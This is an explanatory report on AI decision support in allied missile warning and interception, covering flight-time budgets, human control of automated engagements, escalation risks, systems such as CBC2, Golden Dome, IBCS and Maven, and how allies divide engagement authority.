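# AI Decision Support in Allied Missile Warning and Interception: Shared Command, Escalation and Crisis Stability

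## How do allies detect and intercept a missile together?

Missile defence means finding a missile soon after launch and destroying it before it reaches its target. Allied states increasingly share this work. On 13 April 2024, Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, along with drones and cruise missiles. Iran had given advance warning, so Israel, the United States, France, the United Kingdom and Jordan had time to activate a large network of sensors and weapons. About half of the ballistic missiles failed on their own. Israeli and American defences stopped perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of the rest, according to the American Physical Society's panel study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025).

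Allied missile defence combines early warning with interception. Early warning means detecting a launch and telling commanders what an adversary fired, from where and towards what. Interception means destroying or disabling a missile, drone or aircraft before it arrives. Command and control connects the two, and consists of the people, authority, procedures and networks through which a state directs its forces. Armed forces are now adding AI decision support, software that uses machine learning or related methods to interpret data or recommend actions to a human who decides. It is disputed whether sharing such software ties one state's command to another's, and whether it makes war by accident, escalation or a first strike more or less likely. Much of the dispute concerns the few minutes after a launch.

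### From launch to intercept

A ballistic missile burns its engine for a few minutes at most (the boost phase), coasts through space (the midcourse phase) and then falls back through the atmosphere (the terminal phase). According to the American Physical Society, an intercontinental missile fired from North Korea at the continental United States would spend three to five minutes in boost, 20 to 30 minutes in midcourse and about a minute in terminal flight. The defence against such a missile already crosses borders. The United States owns the 44 interceptors, based in Alaska and California, but some of the radars that would track the missile are in Japan, the United Kingdom and Greenland.

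Satellites and forward radars provide the first notice, within a minute of launch. Infrared sensors on the satellites detect the heat of the exhaust. The resulting alert gives the place and time of the launch. The United States owns the satellites in this example, and a partner would receive the alert over a data link. Fixed rules already govern part of this step. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from a US think tank, describes American warning systems that raise an alert automatically when readings pass a preset threshold and at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Machine learning could give a better picture of ordinary activity over time, which would make unusual activity easier to spot.

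Radar operators use the alert to work out where to look. Two American TPY-2 radars in Japan can follow the missile as it climbs, and larger radars farther along its path take over later. Each radar produces a track, a continuously updated estimate of one object's position, speed and identity. Combining data from several sensors into one set of tracks is called sensor fusion. It is the most obvious use for AI in a shared network, because software has to determine whether a Japanese ship and an American radar are tracking the same missile or two different ones.

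An ally's main contribution at this stage may be its location. The Congressional Budget Office's *Options for Deploying Missile Defenses in Europe*, a 2009 analysis for the US Congress, modelled a forward radar in Azerbaijan to detect Iranian missiles, then moved it to Israel, more than 1,500 km to the south-west. Many missiles bound for eastern Europe would then have flown outside the radar's view, so interceptors in Poland would have had less time and could have defended a smaller area.

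Identifying a warhead is harder than tracking it. Once the engine stops, the warhead travels with spent rocket stages, debris and perhaps decoys, and in the vacuum of space a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The defender must judge which object to hit. The United States has two radars for making this judgement, one on a floating platform and one in Alaska, and the American Physical Society notes that planned Japanese radars at sea could add coverage early in the flight if the two countries connected them. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to help tell warheads from decoys by quickly combining different kinds of sensor data. But a learned classifier depends on examples, and the American Physical Society points out that the defender is unlikely to have detailed information about an adversary's decoys beforehand. An adversary can also hide the warhead inside a balloon so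 that it looks like the decoys.

Predicting where a missile will land is comparatively easy. Once its motor burns out, gravity, air resistance and momentum determine its path, so any state with a good track can calculate where and when it will land. AI adds little to that calculation, though it may help more with warheads that manoeuvre. The prediction also matters politically because it shows which ally is under attack.

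The next step is choosing an interceptor. For a missile aimed at Guam, a US island territory in the Pacific, CSIS's *Detecting a North Korean Missile Strike on Guam (Video)* names the SM-3, which is launched from a destroyer, and THAAD, a land-based system on the island. Japanese ships also carry the SM-3. But the Council on Foreign Relations observed that a missile bound for Guam might reach its midcourse phase too late for American or Japanese ships to hit it before it passed over Japan, when Tokyo would most want it destroyed. This step pairs a weapon with a target and sets a deadline for launch. Software can rank the pairings and ration the interceptors. Rationing matters because the United States would fire four or five interceptors at each object it could not identify, according to the American Physical Society, so 44 interceptors would cover about nine to eleven objects.

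Someone with engagement authority, the right to order a weapon to fire at a given target, must then give the order. Rules of engagement are a state's or alliance's orders on when its forces may use force and against what. The state that owns the launcher may hold engagement authority or may have delegated it to an allied commander. AI can make a recommendation to the person who decides, and ordinary software can carry out the order immediately.

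In the last minute, the interceptor's kill vehicle, the part that steers into the target, detects the warhead and the objects travelling with it as points of light. It cannot resolve their shapes until a few seconds before the collision. Afterwards, radar and infrared sensors look for signs of a hit, and the target is classed as destroyed, missed or unknown. If this assessment were reliable, the defender could fire, check the result and fire again only if necessary. The American Physical Society says that the US system has never been tested this way, and that its infrared sensors detect flashes but cannot track objects. AI might classify the flashes better, but the sensors were not designed to show whether the interceptor had hit a warhead or a decoy. The interceptors have destroyed their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999, all under scripted conditions.

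### Warning data and fire-control data

Allies can share a missile warning without sharing the means to intercept the missile. According to the news report *North Korean missiles*, North Korea launched a missile at 05:58 Japanese time on 29 August 2017. The Japanese government texted citizens an alert at 06:02, and the missile fell into the sea east of Hokkaido at 06:12. A rough idea of what was coming and where it was heading was enough to send people indoors.

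An interceptor needs far more precise information, usually called fire-control data. A kill vehicle 1.4 metres long has to hit a warhead about a metre long while both travel at several kilometres a second. Errors in a track grow whenever the sensors lose sight of the target. Precision depends partly on the radar's wavelength. The big early-warning radars in England and Greenland use waves about 67 cm long, according to the Congressional Budget Office, while radars meant for more precise work use waves of about 3 cm, which give much sharper resolution. One radar can serve both purposes. Saltini and colleagues describe two modes for the TPY-2, one for detecting missiles as they rise and another for guiding interceptors towards a descending warhead.

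An early version of the SM-3 could hit a target only within range of its own ship's radar, because it needed updates from that radar during flight. The Congressional Budget Office expected this restriction to last until around 2015. Once a ship can fire on a track from a distant radar, a partner that supplies fire-control data takes part in the shot and may be able to prevent it by withholding the data. A partner that only passes on a warning is less involved in the shot and less able to prevent it.

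### How many minutes remain for a decision

The Congressional Budget Office's model contains a simple time budget. Rearranged to show what is left for people, it reads:

time to decide and launch = missile's flight time to the intercept point − interceptor's flight time − burn time − 30 seconds − radar delay − 5 seconds

The 30 seconds give a satellite time to establish that the engine has stopped, and the 5 seconds give a radar time to measure the resulting path. The radar delay is zero if a radar already has the missile in view at burnout, and longer if it does not. In the model, the decision and launch together take at least 30 seconds. A commander could fire before burnout and defend a larger area, but the interceptor would be less likely to hit because nobody can yet project the missile's path accurately.

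Flight time depends mainly on distance. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation classes missiles as short-range (under 1,000 km), medium-range (1,000 to 3,000 km), intermediate-range (3,000 to 5,500 km) and intercontinental (above 5,500 km). For the shorter distances, flight time is roughly that of an object thrown at 45 degrees, which covers a range R in √(2R/g) seconds, where g is the acceleration of gravity. For the roughly 3,400 km from North Korea to Guam, this gives about 14 minutes of coasting, and CSIS quotes estimates of 14 to 17 minutes for the whole flight.

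The table applies the time budget to three missiles. The National Academy of Sciences' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021) gives the ranges of the two shorter-range missiles and the 98-second burn of the medium-range one. The intercontinental missile's flight time and burn come from the American Physical Society. The intercept points, the interceptor flight times, which depend on where the paths cross, and the short-range missile's one-minute burn are illustrative assumptions. Radar delay is set at zero, which favours the defender.

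| Missile | Launch to impact | Burn time | Assumed intercept | Assumed interceptor flight | Left to decide and launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range (Iran's Shahab-1, 300 km) | about 5 min | 1 min | 20 s before impact | 30 s | under 3 min |
| Medium-range (Iran's Shahab-3, flown 1,300 km) | about 10 min | 98 s | 2 min before impact | 3 min | about 3 min |
| Intercontinental (North Korea to Boston) | about 40 min | 5 min | 25 min after launch | 10 min | about 9 min |

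These figures are generous, and they assume a single shot at a single missile. A defender who wants to see the result of a first intercontinental shot before firing again must order the first one about ten minutes earlier, which uses up the whole margin. The flight times are also uncertain. In The Independent's *Donald Trump would have '10 minutes to react'*, the rocket analyst Markus Schiller estimated that a North Korean missile would reach Washington within 30 minutes, while the physicist David Wright estimated 38 to 39. The difference between their estimates is about as long as the decision window.

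Trying to hit a missile while its engine is still burning leaves too little time for a call between two allied capitals. Wilkening (2004), in *Airborne Boost-Phase Ballistic Missile Defense*, put the whole interval for intercepting theatre-range missiles, those that threaten a region rather than another continent, at one to three minutes. Against an intercontinental missile, the American Physical Society calculates that an interceptor based on land, at sea or on an aircraft must typically be launched less than a minute after detection. The idea has returned in a proposed American system that would need an estimated 7,800 satellites to engage ten missiles in their first three to five minutes of flight, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026).

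The budget also shows where AI could save time. In the medium-range case the missile flies for about 610 seconds. Satellite confirmation and radar measurement take 35 of those seconds, so even instantaneous software could save only about half a minute there. AI cannot shorten the burn or the interceptor's flight, which are set by physics. Any larger saving has to come from the three minutes set aside for people, either by helping them understand the situation sooner or by taking over part of the decision. The physical limits are the same however many states are involved, but the 30-second minimum applies less well to an alliance, because the Congressional Budget Office modelled American interceptors and included no time for consulting an ally.

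### Rules, learned models and human control

"AI" covers several kinds of software that fail in different ways. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that a criticism of one military system often does not apply to another, and asks writers to specify which system they mean. Three kinds of software matter for missile defence.

Rule-based automation follows instructions that people wrote in advance. Military decision aids of this sort date from the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees. A rule-based system might send an alert when two sensors pass a threshold, or fire when a track meets set conditions on speed, height and heading. An engineer can read the rule and see why the system acted, but the system is weak in situations that the rule's author did not foresee.

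Machine learning software uses patterns it finds in large amounts of data instead of handwritten rules. It suits problems such as recognising an object from a radar return, where no one can write a complete rule. Its errors are harder to anticipate, particularly when an attack looks unlike the training data. Real missile attacks are rare, so much of that data must come from tests and simulation.

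Wood and colleagues list briefings, draft reports and narrative explanations among the advertised military uses of language models, which are machine learning models trained on text. A language model is therefore more likely to summarise a crisis for a commander than to steer an interceptor. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, considered the models of that time too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions. Shanahan worried most about indirect influence, where leaders do not know that a model has shaped the assessment in front of them.

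It is unclear how much AI is already used in nuclear warning. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that integration has begun. Their evidence includes a 2025 statement by US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, that AI is central to modernising its networks, including for sharing information rapidly with allies. Shanahan, writing two months later, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but thought it nearly certain that AI would be added to neighbouring systems. The two views differ less than they seem to, because many of the sensors and networks in question serve both nuclear and conventional missions.

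Designers of any missile defense software must decide what the human does. With a human in the loop, an officer must approve each interceptor launch. With a human on the loop, the system fires at tracks that meet its criteria unless the supervising officer intervenes. The difference matters more as the number of missiles grows. North Korea launched four medium-range missiles simultaneously in March 2017, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Missile Defense 101*. An officer who had to approve four engagements in turn within three minutes would have 45 seconds for each.

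Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) simulated this pressure in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a US Naval Postgraduate School project. They divided the available time among finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing a threat. People made the decisions in the low-stress scenario, AI assisted them in two moderate-stress scenarios, and the process was fully automated in the high-stress scenario. The simulation concerned timing in a modelled defence, so it provides little evidence about whether the faster decisions would be good or whether an ally would accept them.

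### Crisis stability, escalation and entanglement

Crisis stability means that no side in a crisis gains by striking first or fears that the other will. It depends heavily on whether each side believes it could still retaliate after being hit. Shanahan gives the example of AI that reliably locates mobile launchers and missile submarines. A state that thought its adversary could find its launchers and submarines would be less confident that it could strike back, and would have more reason to use its weapons early. Better early warning could instead improve stability by giving leaders a more accurate picture and fewer reasons to act on a guess.

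Escalation can be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. It is deliberate when a state knowingly raises the level of violence, for instance by bombing an enemy's launch sites to stop further attacks. It is inadvertent when a state acts deliberately but does not foresee the effect on the other side. For example, an attacker might destroy a radar to protect its conventional missiles without realising that the other side would interpret the loss as preparation for a nuclear strike. Escalation is accidental when it starts with something no responsible authority intended, such as a false alarm that sets off a launch or an interceptor that hits an airliner. These categories matter for judging AI because software that reduces accidents may do nothing about misread intentions.

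The word "entanglement" is confusing here because writers use it for different problems. Command entanglement means that a state depends so heavily on a partner's data, software or authority that it cannot readily decide, refuse or act alone. An example would be a navy whose interceptors could fire only on tracks from an ally's network. Entrapment means that an ally draws a state into a conflict it would otherwise have stayed out of. This might happen to Japan if North Korea attacked it for hosting radars that helped to defend Guam. Nuclear-conventional entanglement means that nuclear and non-nuclear missions use the same sensors, networks or weapons, so an attack on one mission threatens the other. For example, a strike on the radars in Japan during a conventional war would also remove part of America's warning of a nuclear attack.

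## Which AI decision aids are in use or being tested?

Five command systems matter most for AI in allied missile defence. The United States and Canada share one for air defence, Poland uses a US Army system to run its batteries, and NATO has its own version of a US data and targeting system. The command software for Golden Dome, the planned missile shield for the US homeland, is still being tested. The US Air Force has also tested experimental planning tools with Canadian and British officers.

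Officials describe most of these systems as "AI-enabled", but the term could refer to a learned model that picks an interceptor or just a screen that merges radar feeds. In the table, "asserted" means an official or supplier has said the system uses AI, and "documented" means a source names the task a learned model performs. Published error rates would be better evidence, but there are none for any of the five systems.

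| System | Takes in | Produces | Users | Status in late 2026 | Learned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-Based Command and Control (CBC2) | Hundreds of radar and other data feeds | One air picture and possible responses | US and Canadian air defence operators | Delivered to all sectors by September 2024 | Asserted |
| Golden Dome command software | Military, commercial, civil and some allied sensor data | An interceptor for each threat, and possibly the order to fire | US Northern Command | In testing, first operation planned for summer 2028 | Asserted |
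| DASH planning tools | Simulated combat problems | Several alternative plans | US, Canadian and British officers | Experimental | Asserted |
| Integrated Battle Command System | Data from connected radars and aircraft | Tracks precise enough to fire on | Polish and US forces | In service in Poland | Neither asserted nor documented |
| Maven Smart System | Data from many sources | Identified objects, tracked targets and available weapons (US version) | US commands; NATO has its own version | In use | Documented in part for the US version, asserted for NATO's |

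### Cloud-Based Command and Control at NORAD

The United States and Canada jointly run the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which warns both governments of an attack and guards the air approaches to the continent. Operators in its regional centres, called sectors, use software called CBC2 to see what is in the air and help them decide how to respond. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force deploys cloud-based C2 capability to all NORAD air defense sectors*, CBC2 brings hundreds of radar and data feeds into a single interface. The US Air Force began replacing the older software in the eastern sector in October 2023, and by September 2024 it had delivered CBC2 to every sector in both countries.

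The Canadian sector, at North Bay in Ontario, demonstrated CBC2 in January 2024. The Canadian Armed Forces' *Canadian Air Defence Sector introduces new cloud-based command-and-control system* (2024) describes a gradual handover, in which Canadian operators would try the software and give the developers feedback before switching to it fully. Canada pays its share from a 20-year, C$38.6 billion plan to modernise NORAD. But the US Air Force manages the development and an American contractor, SAIC, integrates the software, so Canadian operators influence CBC2 mainly as its users.

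The evidence for AI in CBC2 is thin. The Canadian Armed Forces said that CBC2 incorporates AI and machine learning, and that the platform itself develops courses of action for leaders to choose from, which might include sending two particular fighters to meet an unidentified aircraft. *WADS rolls out new cloud-based command and control system*, from NORAD's Western Air Defense Sector, makes the same claim in almost the same words. The two statements probably draw on one official text, so they count as a single assertion. DefenseScoop instead reports that operators develop the courses of action using the interface, and it does not mention AI. If that is right, CBC2 gives people a better picture of the situation but does not develop options for them. None of the three descriptions specifies a task for a learned model, the data that trained it or its error rate, and engineers can merge radar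 feeds without machine learning.

The evidence that the two countries use the software together is better. The western sector combines members of the Washington Air National Guard with a Canadian detachment. During one week in September, its operators and Air Force testers tested CBC2 in simulated and live missions covering peacetime and wartime homeland defence, but the sector published no results.

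CBC2 also supports air defence, a different job from that of most systems that stop ballistic missiles. Guillot (2026) told the US Senate in *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot, United States Air Force* that NORAD aircraft intercepted long-range Russian aircraft 16 times in 2025. He commands both NORAD and US Northern Command, the purely American command that operates the interceptors against intercontinental missiles. An air defence officer watching a bomber approach may have an hour to decide, so experience with CBC2 is weak evidence of how such software would perform when an officer has three minutes.

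Forecast International's *NORAD's Two Paths Amid Modernization* (2026) describes a new line in the US Air Force's 2027 budget request, worth $39.2 million, for data centres and AI at NORAD and Northern Command. The Air Force wants software that would draft operation plans and summarise intelligence, which are typical tasks for language models, and give analysts "AI driven dashboards and alerts". The request's examples, such as monitoring borders and detecting trafficking, are not closely related to missile defence. The US and Canada have kept investing in NORAD during a trade war, even after the Pentagon paused its participation in a joint US-Canadian defence board in May 2026.

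### Golden Dome's command software

In January 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of Golden Dome, which would connect existing radars and interceptors with new ones, some of them in orbit, to defend the United States against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. The Pentagon puts the cost at $185 billion. The command software has to join what Guillot called "probably a dozen or more" command systems, so that operators can follow a missile on one screen from launch to final descent.

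Nine companies are writing the command-and-control software for Golden Dome. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome* reports that six firms, each with its own Pentagon contract, formed a group, and that the Pentagon later added Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon. The firms decide among themselves who builds what, and they report weekly to General Michael Guetlein, the programme's director. They can vote to expel a member that falls behind, although Guetlein's chief engineer makes the final decision. The government owns the technical baseline, the agreed specification that all the firms build to. The group also includes Anduril and Palantir, according to GovCon Wire's *Anduril, Palantir Help Advance Golden Dome Software*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

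Guetlein said in March 2026 that a live demonstration had shown the software to be "comparable" to older systems at the Missile Defense Agency and in the Army. That is a modest result for software meant to replace a patchwork of older systems, though little more could be expected of an early version. MeriTalk's *First Golden Dome Site Is Operational* cites Guetlein as saying that larger tests took place in December 2025 and summer 2026. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that these tests were meant to check the software and try new links between sensors and weapons, over the largest distances the programme could arrange. One test took place in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico.

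In November Marcia Holmes, the programme's deputy director, said the command system had "passed with flying colors". But DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) noted that details of the tests were hard to obtain. The Pentagon has not published how many targets the software handled, whether a learned model chose the interceptors or whether any data came from an ally, so outsiders have only the programme's own assessment. Guetlein says the secrecy is deliberate, to avoid helping adversaries.

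Another part of Golden Dome shows why early verdicts call for caution. In August Guetlein told reporters that all the companies competing to build space-based interceptors looked "positive" at the first milestone and would continue, but said he had not yet seen the results. On 30 November, CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports* reported that officials had dropped SpaceX, Turion Space and General Dynamics Mission Systems from the software side of that competition because they had not performed well enough at the same milestone. The three were working on software to control the orbiting interceptors, which is separate from the nine firms' work. SpaceX is still involved in other software for the shield.

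In remarks on 11 August, reported in Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*, Guetlein said AI's main use in Golden Dome is to combine sensor data from military, commercial, civil and "in some cases" allied sources. He said the system also needs AI to choose the best weapon for each threat, guide the engagement, fire and assess the damage. These are intended functions, and he did not say which of them already use learned models.

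Allied participation is even less settled. Guetlein told the Senate in April that the programme would "eventually" integrate capabilities developed by allies (*Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America*, 2026). He did not specify which allies would contribute, and his statement does not mention AI. An ally's influence would depend on whether it supplied launch warnings or fire-control data. "Allied" data might also mean data from US equipment that an ally hosts, such as the radars in Japan.

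Allies may encounter the software sooner through US forces stationed in their regions. In remarks published by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, Guillot said in February 2026 that Golden Dome's command and control would also be useful to US forces elsewhere in the world. Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* also reported that the system could migrate to forces overseas. Sean Gainey, who led the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command until he retired in 2026, expects that the architecture could support regional missile defence, according to MeriTalk's *Golden Dome Technologies Could Reshape US Missile Defense, Retired General Says*. This is only a possibility for now, but if it happened, software designed to defend American cities would be recommending shots over Japan or the Gulf, where the host country has its own forces in the same airspace.

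The first version will probably be limited. Guetlein said in September that the 2028 stage would protect against a "coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", meaning a small strike aimed at the national leadership or launched by a country such as North Korea. The full system would follow in 2035. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests the 2028 version could consist of the existing interceptors in Alaska, some Patriot and THAAD batteries, and extra protection for Washington. A task force of about 100 people in Colorado is preparing to operate it. Officers would have only a few missiles to track, so they would need full automation less than Guetlein's plans for the complete system imply.

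Even that schedule depends on Congress. The programme has been funded mainly by nearly $25 billion that Congress approved in 2025 through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority. For 2027 the Pentagon requested about $17.5 billion, all but $398 million of it through the same procedure. By early December 2026 that route no longer appeared viable, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'*. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that a Senate bill would instead provide $9.4 billion in regular funding, roughly $8.1 billion less than the full request.

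The White House has asked for $5 billion in a stopgap bill to keep production going after current government funding expires on 11 December, according to *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026). Holmes said in November that the programme was not concerned, because its 2026 money was already under contract. Those contracts may well carry the work through the winter. But the tests that would show whether the software can cope with a complicated attack are the larger ones planned for the coming year, and those need 2027 money.

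### Golden Dome's automation setting

Guetlein wants operators to be able to choose how much of the process runs by itself, "from none to fully automated". A human would be in the loop for every shot at the lowest level of automation and on the loop at the highest. On 14 September he added that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move towards automation as a threat accelerates (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026, *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*).

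Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome and accept that people cannot approve each shot against a very large attack. They object that Guetlein described a slider without saying who moves it. Someone must decide when the threat has accelerated and which engagements the software may then take on its own. They compare this with Israel's civil defence alerts, where a radar detection can set off a warning within seconds without human involvement, because officials wrote the rules beforehand and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. The comparison is limited because a mistaken interceptor launch might destroy an aircraft, whereas a false alert sends people into shelters unnecessarily.

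The effect of the setting depends a good deal on when someone changes it. A commander who raises it after a launch uses up some of the few minutes available. Raising it at the start of a crisis avoids that delay, but the system could then fire without approval when a false alarm would be especially dangerous. The software could also raise the setting automatically once it detected enough incoming objects, but an adversary might learn what triggers the change, a risk Gopalaswamy and Dant also note. An ally whose radar fed the system would want to know the setting, since its data could contribute to a shot that no person had approved.

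Major General Mark Piper, deputy director of operations at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command, has called for an automated network that detects threats and responds in milliseconds, in place of isolated systems that run at human speed, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. Software that fast would still have to wait for sensor data, so most of the time it could save is now reserved for human judgement.

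Gopalaswamy and Dant also searched the contracts awarded for interceptors, satellites and launches, and found none for the rules that would connect sensor to shooter or for a way to rehearse those rules. They write from the point of view of companies that hope to sell such work, and the nine-firm consortium is already building command software. However, the Pentagon has described tests only of that software and its data links, not of rules for when to fire.

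### Experiments with Canadian and British officers

The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools with allies in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Canadian and British operators joined Americans for the third round, DASH 3, at an Air Force battle management laboratory in Las Vegas in 2025. *US, Allies Test AI-Enabled Human-Machine Teaming in Coalition Battle Management Sprint* (Smith, 2026) reports that six industry teams and one Air Force team supplied the tools. For each simulated combat problem, the software proposed several courses of action and the operators made the final decision.

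The problems covered long-range strikes, managing radio and radar frequencies, space and cyber operations, and dispersing aircraft among small bases. The software weighed factors such as risk, fuel, timing, routes and the mix of forces for each plan. An Air Force official said the tools produced several workable options in seconds, while traditional methods took minutes. Participants reported growing more confident in the tools during the sprint, and one American lieutenant described the software's plans as starting points that people could refine.

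The speed is encouraging, but Smith reports no error rates, so the value of the time saved is hard to judge. If a tool offers five plans in ten seconds and one would leave an aircraft without enough fuel to get home, finding the bad plan could take operators longer than drafting a plan by hand. The operators may have grown more confident because they learned what the tools do well, or only because they became used to accepting the tools' suggestions. The Air Force Materiel Command's summary that the coalition experiments "tested and refined AI's potential" adds no measurements.

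None of the DASH 3 tasks was missile defence. Planning a long-range strike involves many variables, and officers can spend several minutes improving a draft. In missile defence there are fewer options, the missile's flight sets the deadline, and a second attempt may be impossible. Missile defence software may therefore be more useful if it gets one plan right than if it generates many.

The coalition part of the experiment was easier than real cooperation would be, because everything in it was unclassified. The Air Force chose this format to make it easier for allies to take part and to find compatibility problems early, and it seems to have let officers from three countries work with the same tools. In a real crisis, much of the relevant data would be secret. An ally without access to all of it could receive different recommendations from the same software, or be unable to check the ones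 it received. The Air Force planned further experiments for 2026.

### The Integrated Battle Command System in Poland

A Patriot battery traditionally fires only at what its own radar can detect. The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) removes this limit by putting radars and launchers on a common network. Laird (2026), in *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, describes the principle as "any sensor, best shooter". The system fuses data from any connected sensor, whichever service or country owns it, into one air picture. It then sends tracks precise enough for fire control to the launcher in the best position. A battery could therefore fire at a cruise missile that a hill still hid from its own radar.

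Poland has fielded IBCS as the command system for Wisła, its air and missile defence system, and the US military has chosen it for the defence of Guam. IBCS is more directly involved in interception than any other allied system described here because it supplies the data used to guide interceptors, whereas CBC2 and Maven help officers understand a situation and weigh responses.

IBCS is also the system least clearly based on AI. Laird's description does not mention learned models, and rule-based software can match launchers to targets without them. Major General Frank Lozano, who runs the Army's missile and space programmes, said the service wants "more AI-enabled fire control" to reduce the number of people needed to run each system, GovCon Wire reported. He was describing a goal for the Army in general. Poland's experience with IBCS can therefore show how allies handle shared software and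 precise tracks, but not yet how they handle the output of learned models.

Claims about how well IBCS performs need confirmation. Laird credits it with an exceptional record in flight tests that linked Patriot batteries, several radars and the F-35 fighter, but does not give the number of attempts or hits. Laird wrote the article to argue for buying more of the system, including quadrupling production for about $720 million a year. Tests are also easier for a network than combat, since the testers know which aircraft are friendly and nobody is trying to jam the links.

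### NATO's version of Maven

Maven is the system with the longest record of using AI. The Pentagon started it in 2017 as a tool for identifying objects of interest. According to The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders*, the US version can now combine data from several sources, track targets and recommend which available weapons to use against them. In March 2026 the Pentagon moved oversight of Maven to its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and made AI-enabled decisions central to its plan to connect all the US military services.

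According to the same article, Maven has cut the time between detecting a target and attacking it from hours to minutes. Its references for this passage are an announcement by Palantir, which develops the Maven Smart System, and an explainer from CSIS, so the figure needs independent confirmation. Even if the figure is correct, the time saved matters more for bombing launchers on the ground than for interception, because a defender has only minutes once a missile is in the air. Maven is more likely to contribute to missile defence by finding launchers before they fire or by helping a headquarters decide where to place interceptors.

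Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform* reported that US Northern Command is adopting Maven to share live information about threats, targets and supplies with other US commands. NATO has its own variant, also developed by Palantir, according to Forecast International. That report does not establish which of the US version's learned functions NATO has switched on, which members' data the system receives or whether its recommendations extend to air and missile defence. The US version's record is the best available guide to what NATO's could do, but it covers only one country's forces working with their own data.

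An alliance has more trouble supplying that data. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, written around the alliance's 75th anniversary, identified data sharing between national systems as a basic obstacle and warned that poor sharing could lead to decisions based on old data. A headquarters can often plan the next day's operations with an hour-old report, but a battery commander cannot fire on a track that stopped updating a minute ago. NATO has adopted principles for responsible AI, including reliability and traceability, but it cannot enforce AI standards on its members. One country might test a model thoroughly before connecting it while its neighbour did not, and a commander looking at the combined picture would struggle to tell whose software had labelled which target.

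## Who may order an intercept when several states share the system?

Software can recommend an intercept, but someone with engagement authority must either order it or have already allowed the software to fire. In a shared system, the officer who gives the order may answer to one government while relying on a second government's radar and a third's satellites. Allies assign this authority in different ways. Canada and the United States share missile warnings, but only the United States decides whether to intercept a ballistic missile. NATO members lend forces to an allied commander. The Gulf states coordinate with US forces without a common commander. Japan and South Korea exchange warning data with the United States but make their own decisions about intercepts.

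The table compares the arrangements on the same five questions. Governments publish many of the underlying agreements but keep most rules of engagement secret, so the table shows whose rules apply but little about what those rules allow.

| Arrangement | Who owns the sensor? | Who controls the fused track? | Who holds engagement authority? | Whose rules of engagement? | Who can withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
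| NORAD, ballistic missiles | Mainly the United States | NORAD, with staff from both countries | US Northern Command | United States | Either country can leave NORAD, but only the United States can call off a shot |
| NORAD, aircraft and cruise missiles | Both countries | NORAD | NORAD, within limits set by both governments | Rules both governments accept, subject to national law | Either country |
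| NATO | Member states, with the United States supplying much of the ballistic missile defence | NATO air command, alongside national pictures | Allied commander for forces that members have transferred, national commanders for the rest | NATO's, plus national restrictions | Any member can take back its forces |
| US batteries in Israel and South Korea | United States | US crews, who share data with the host | US commanders | United States | The United States can remove the battery, and the host can end its consent |
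| Gulf states and US Central Command | Each state | No single owner; partners pool what they agree to release | Each state for its own weapons | Each state's own | Any partner |
| Japan, South Korea and the United States | Each state | Each state keeps its own and exchanges warning data | Each state | Each state's own | Any of the three |

### Shared warning and American interception in NORAD

The United States and Canada set up NORAD in 1958 to defend against bombers. The original agreement left discipline, administration and training to national commanders (Government of Canada). Both governments had to approve NORAD's commander and deputy, who could not come from the same country. Under the current agreement, renewed in 2006, the commander answers to both governments through the top military officer of each (Government of Canada). The commander and deputy remain bound by their own country's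 laws and policies. The current agreement has no end date, but the two countries review it at least every four years, or whenever either one asks (NORAD, 2006).

NORAD can shoot as well as warn when the threat is an aircraft or a cruise missile. The United States and Canada both place forces under its operational control, which means that NORAD directs them during operations while each country remains responsible for its own forces. In February 2023, an American F-22 fighter under NORAD shot down an unidentified object over Yukon, in north-western Canada, after Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, ordered it.

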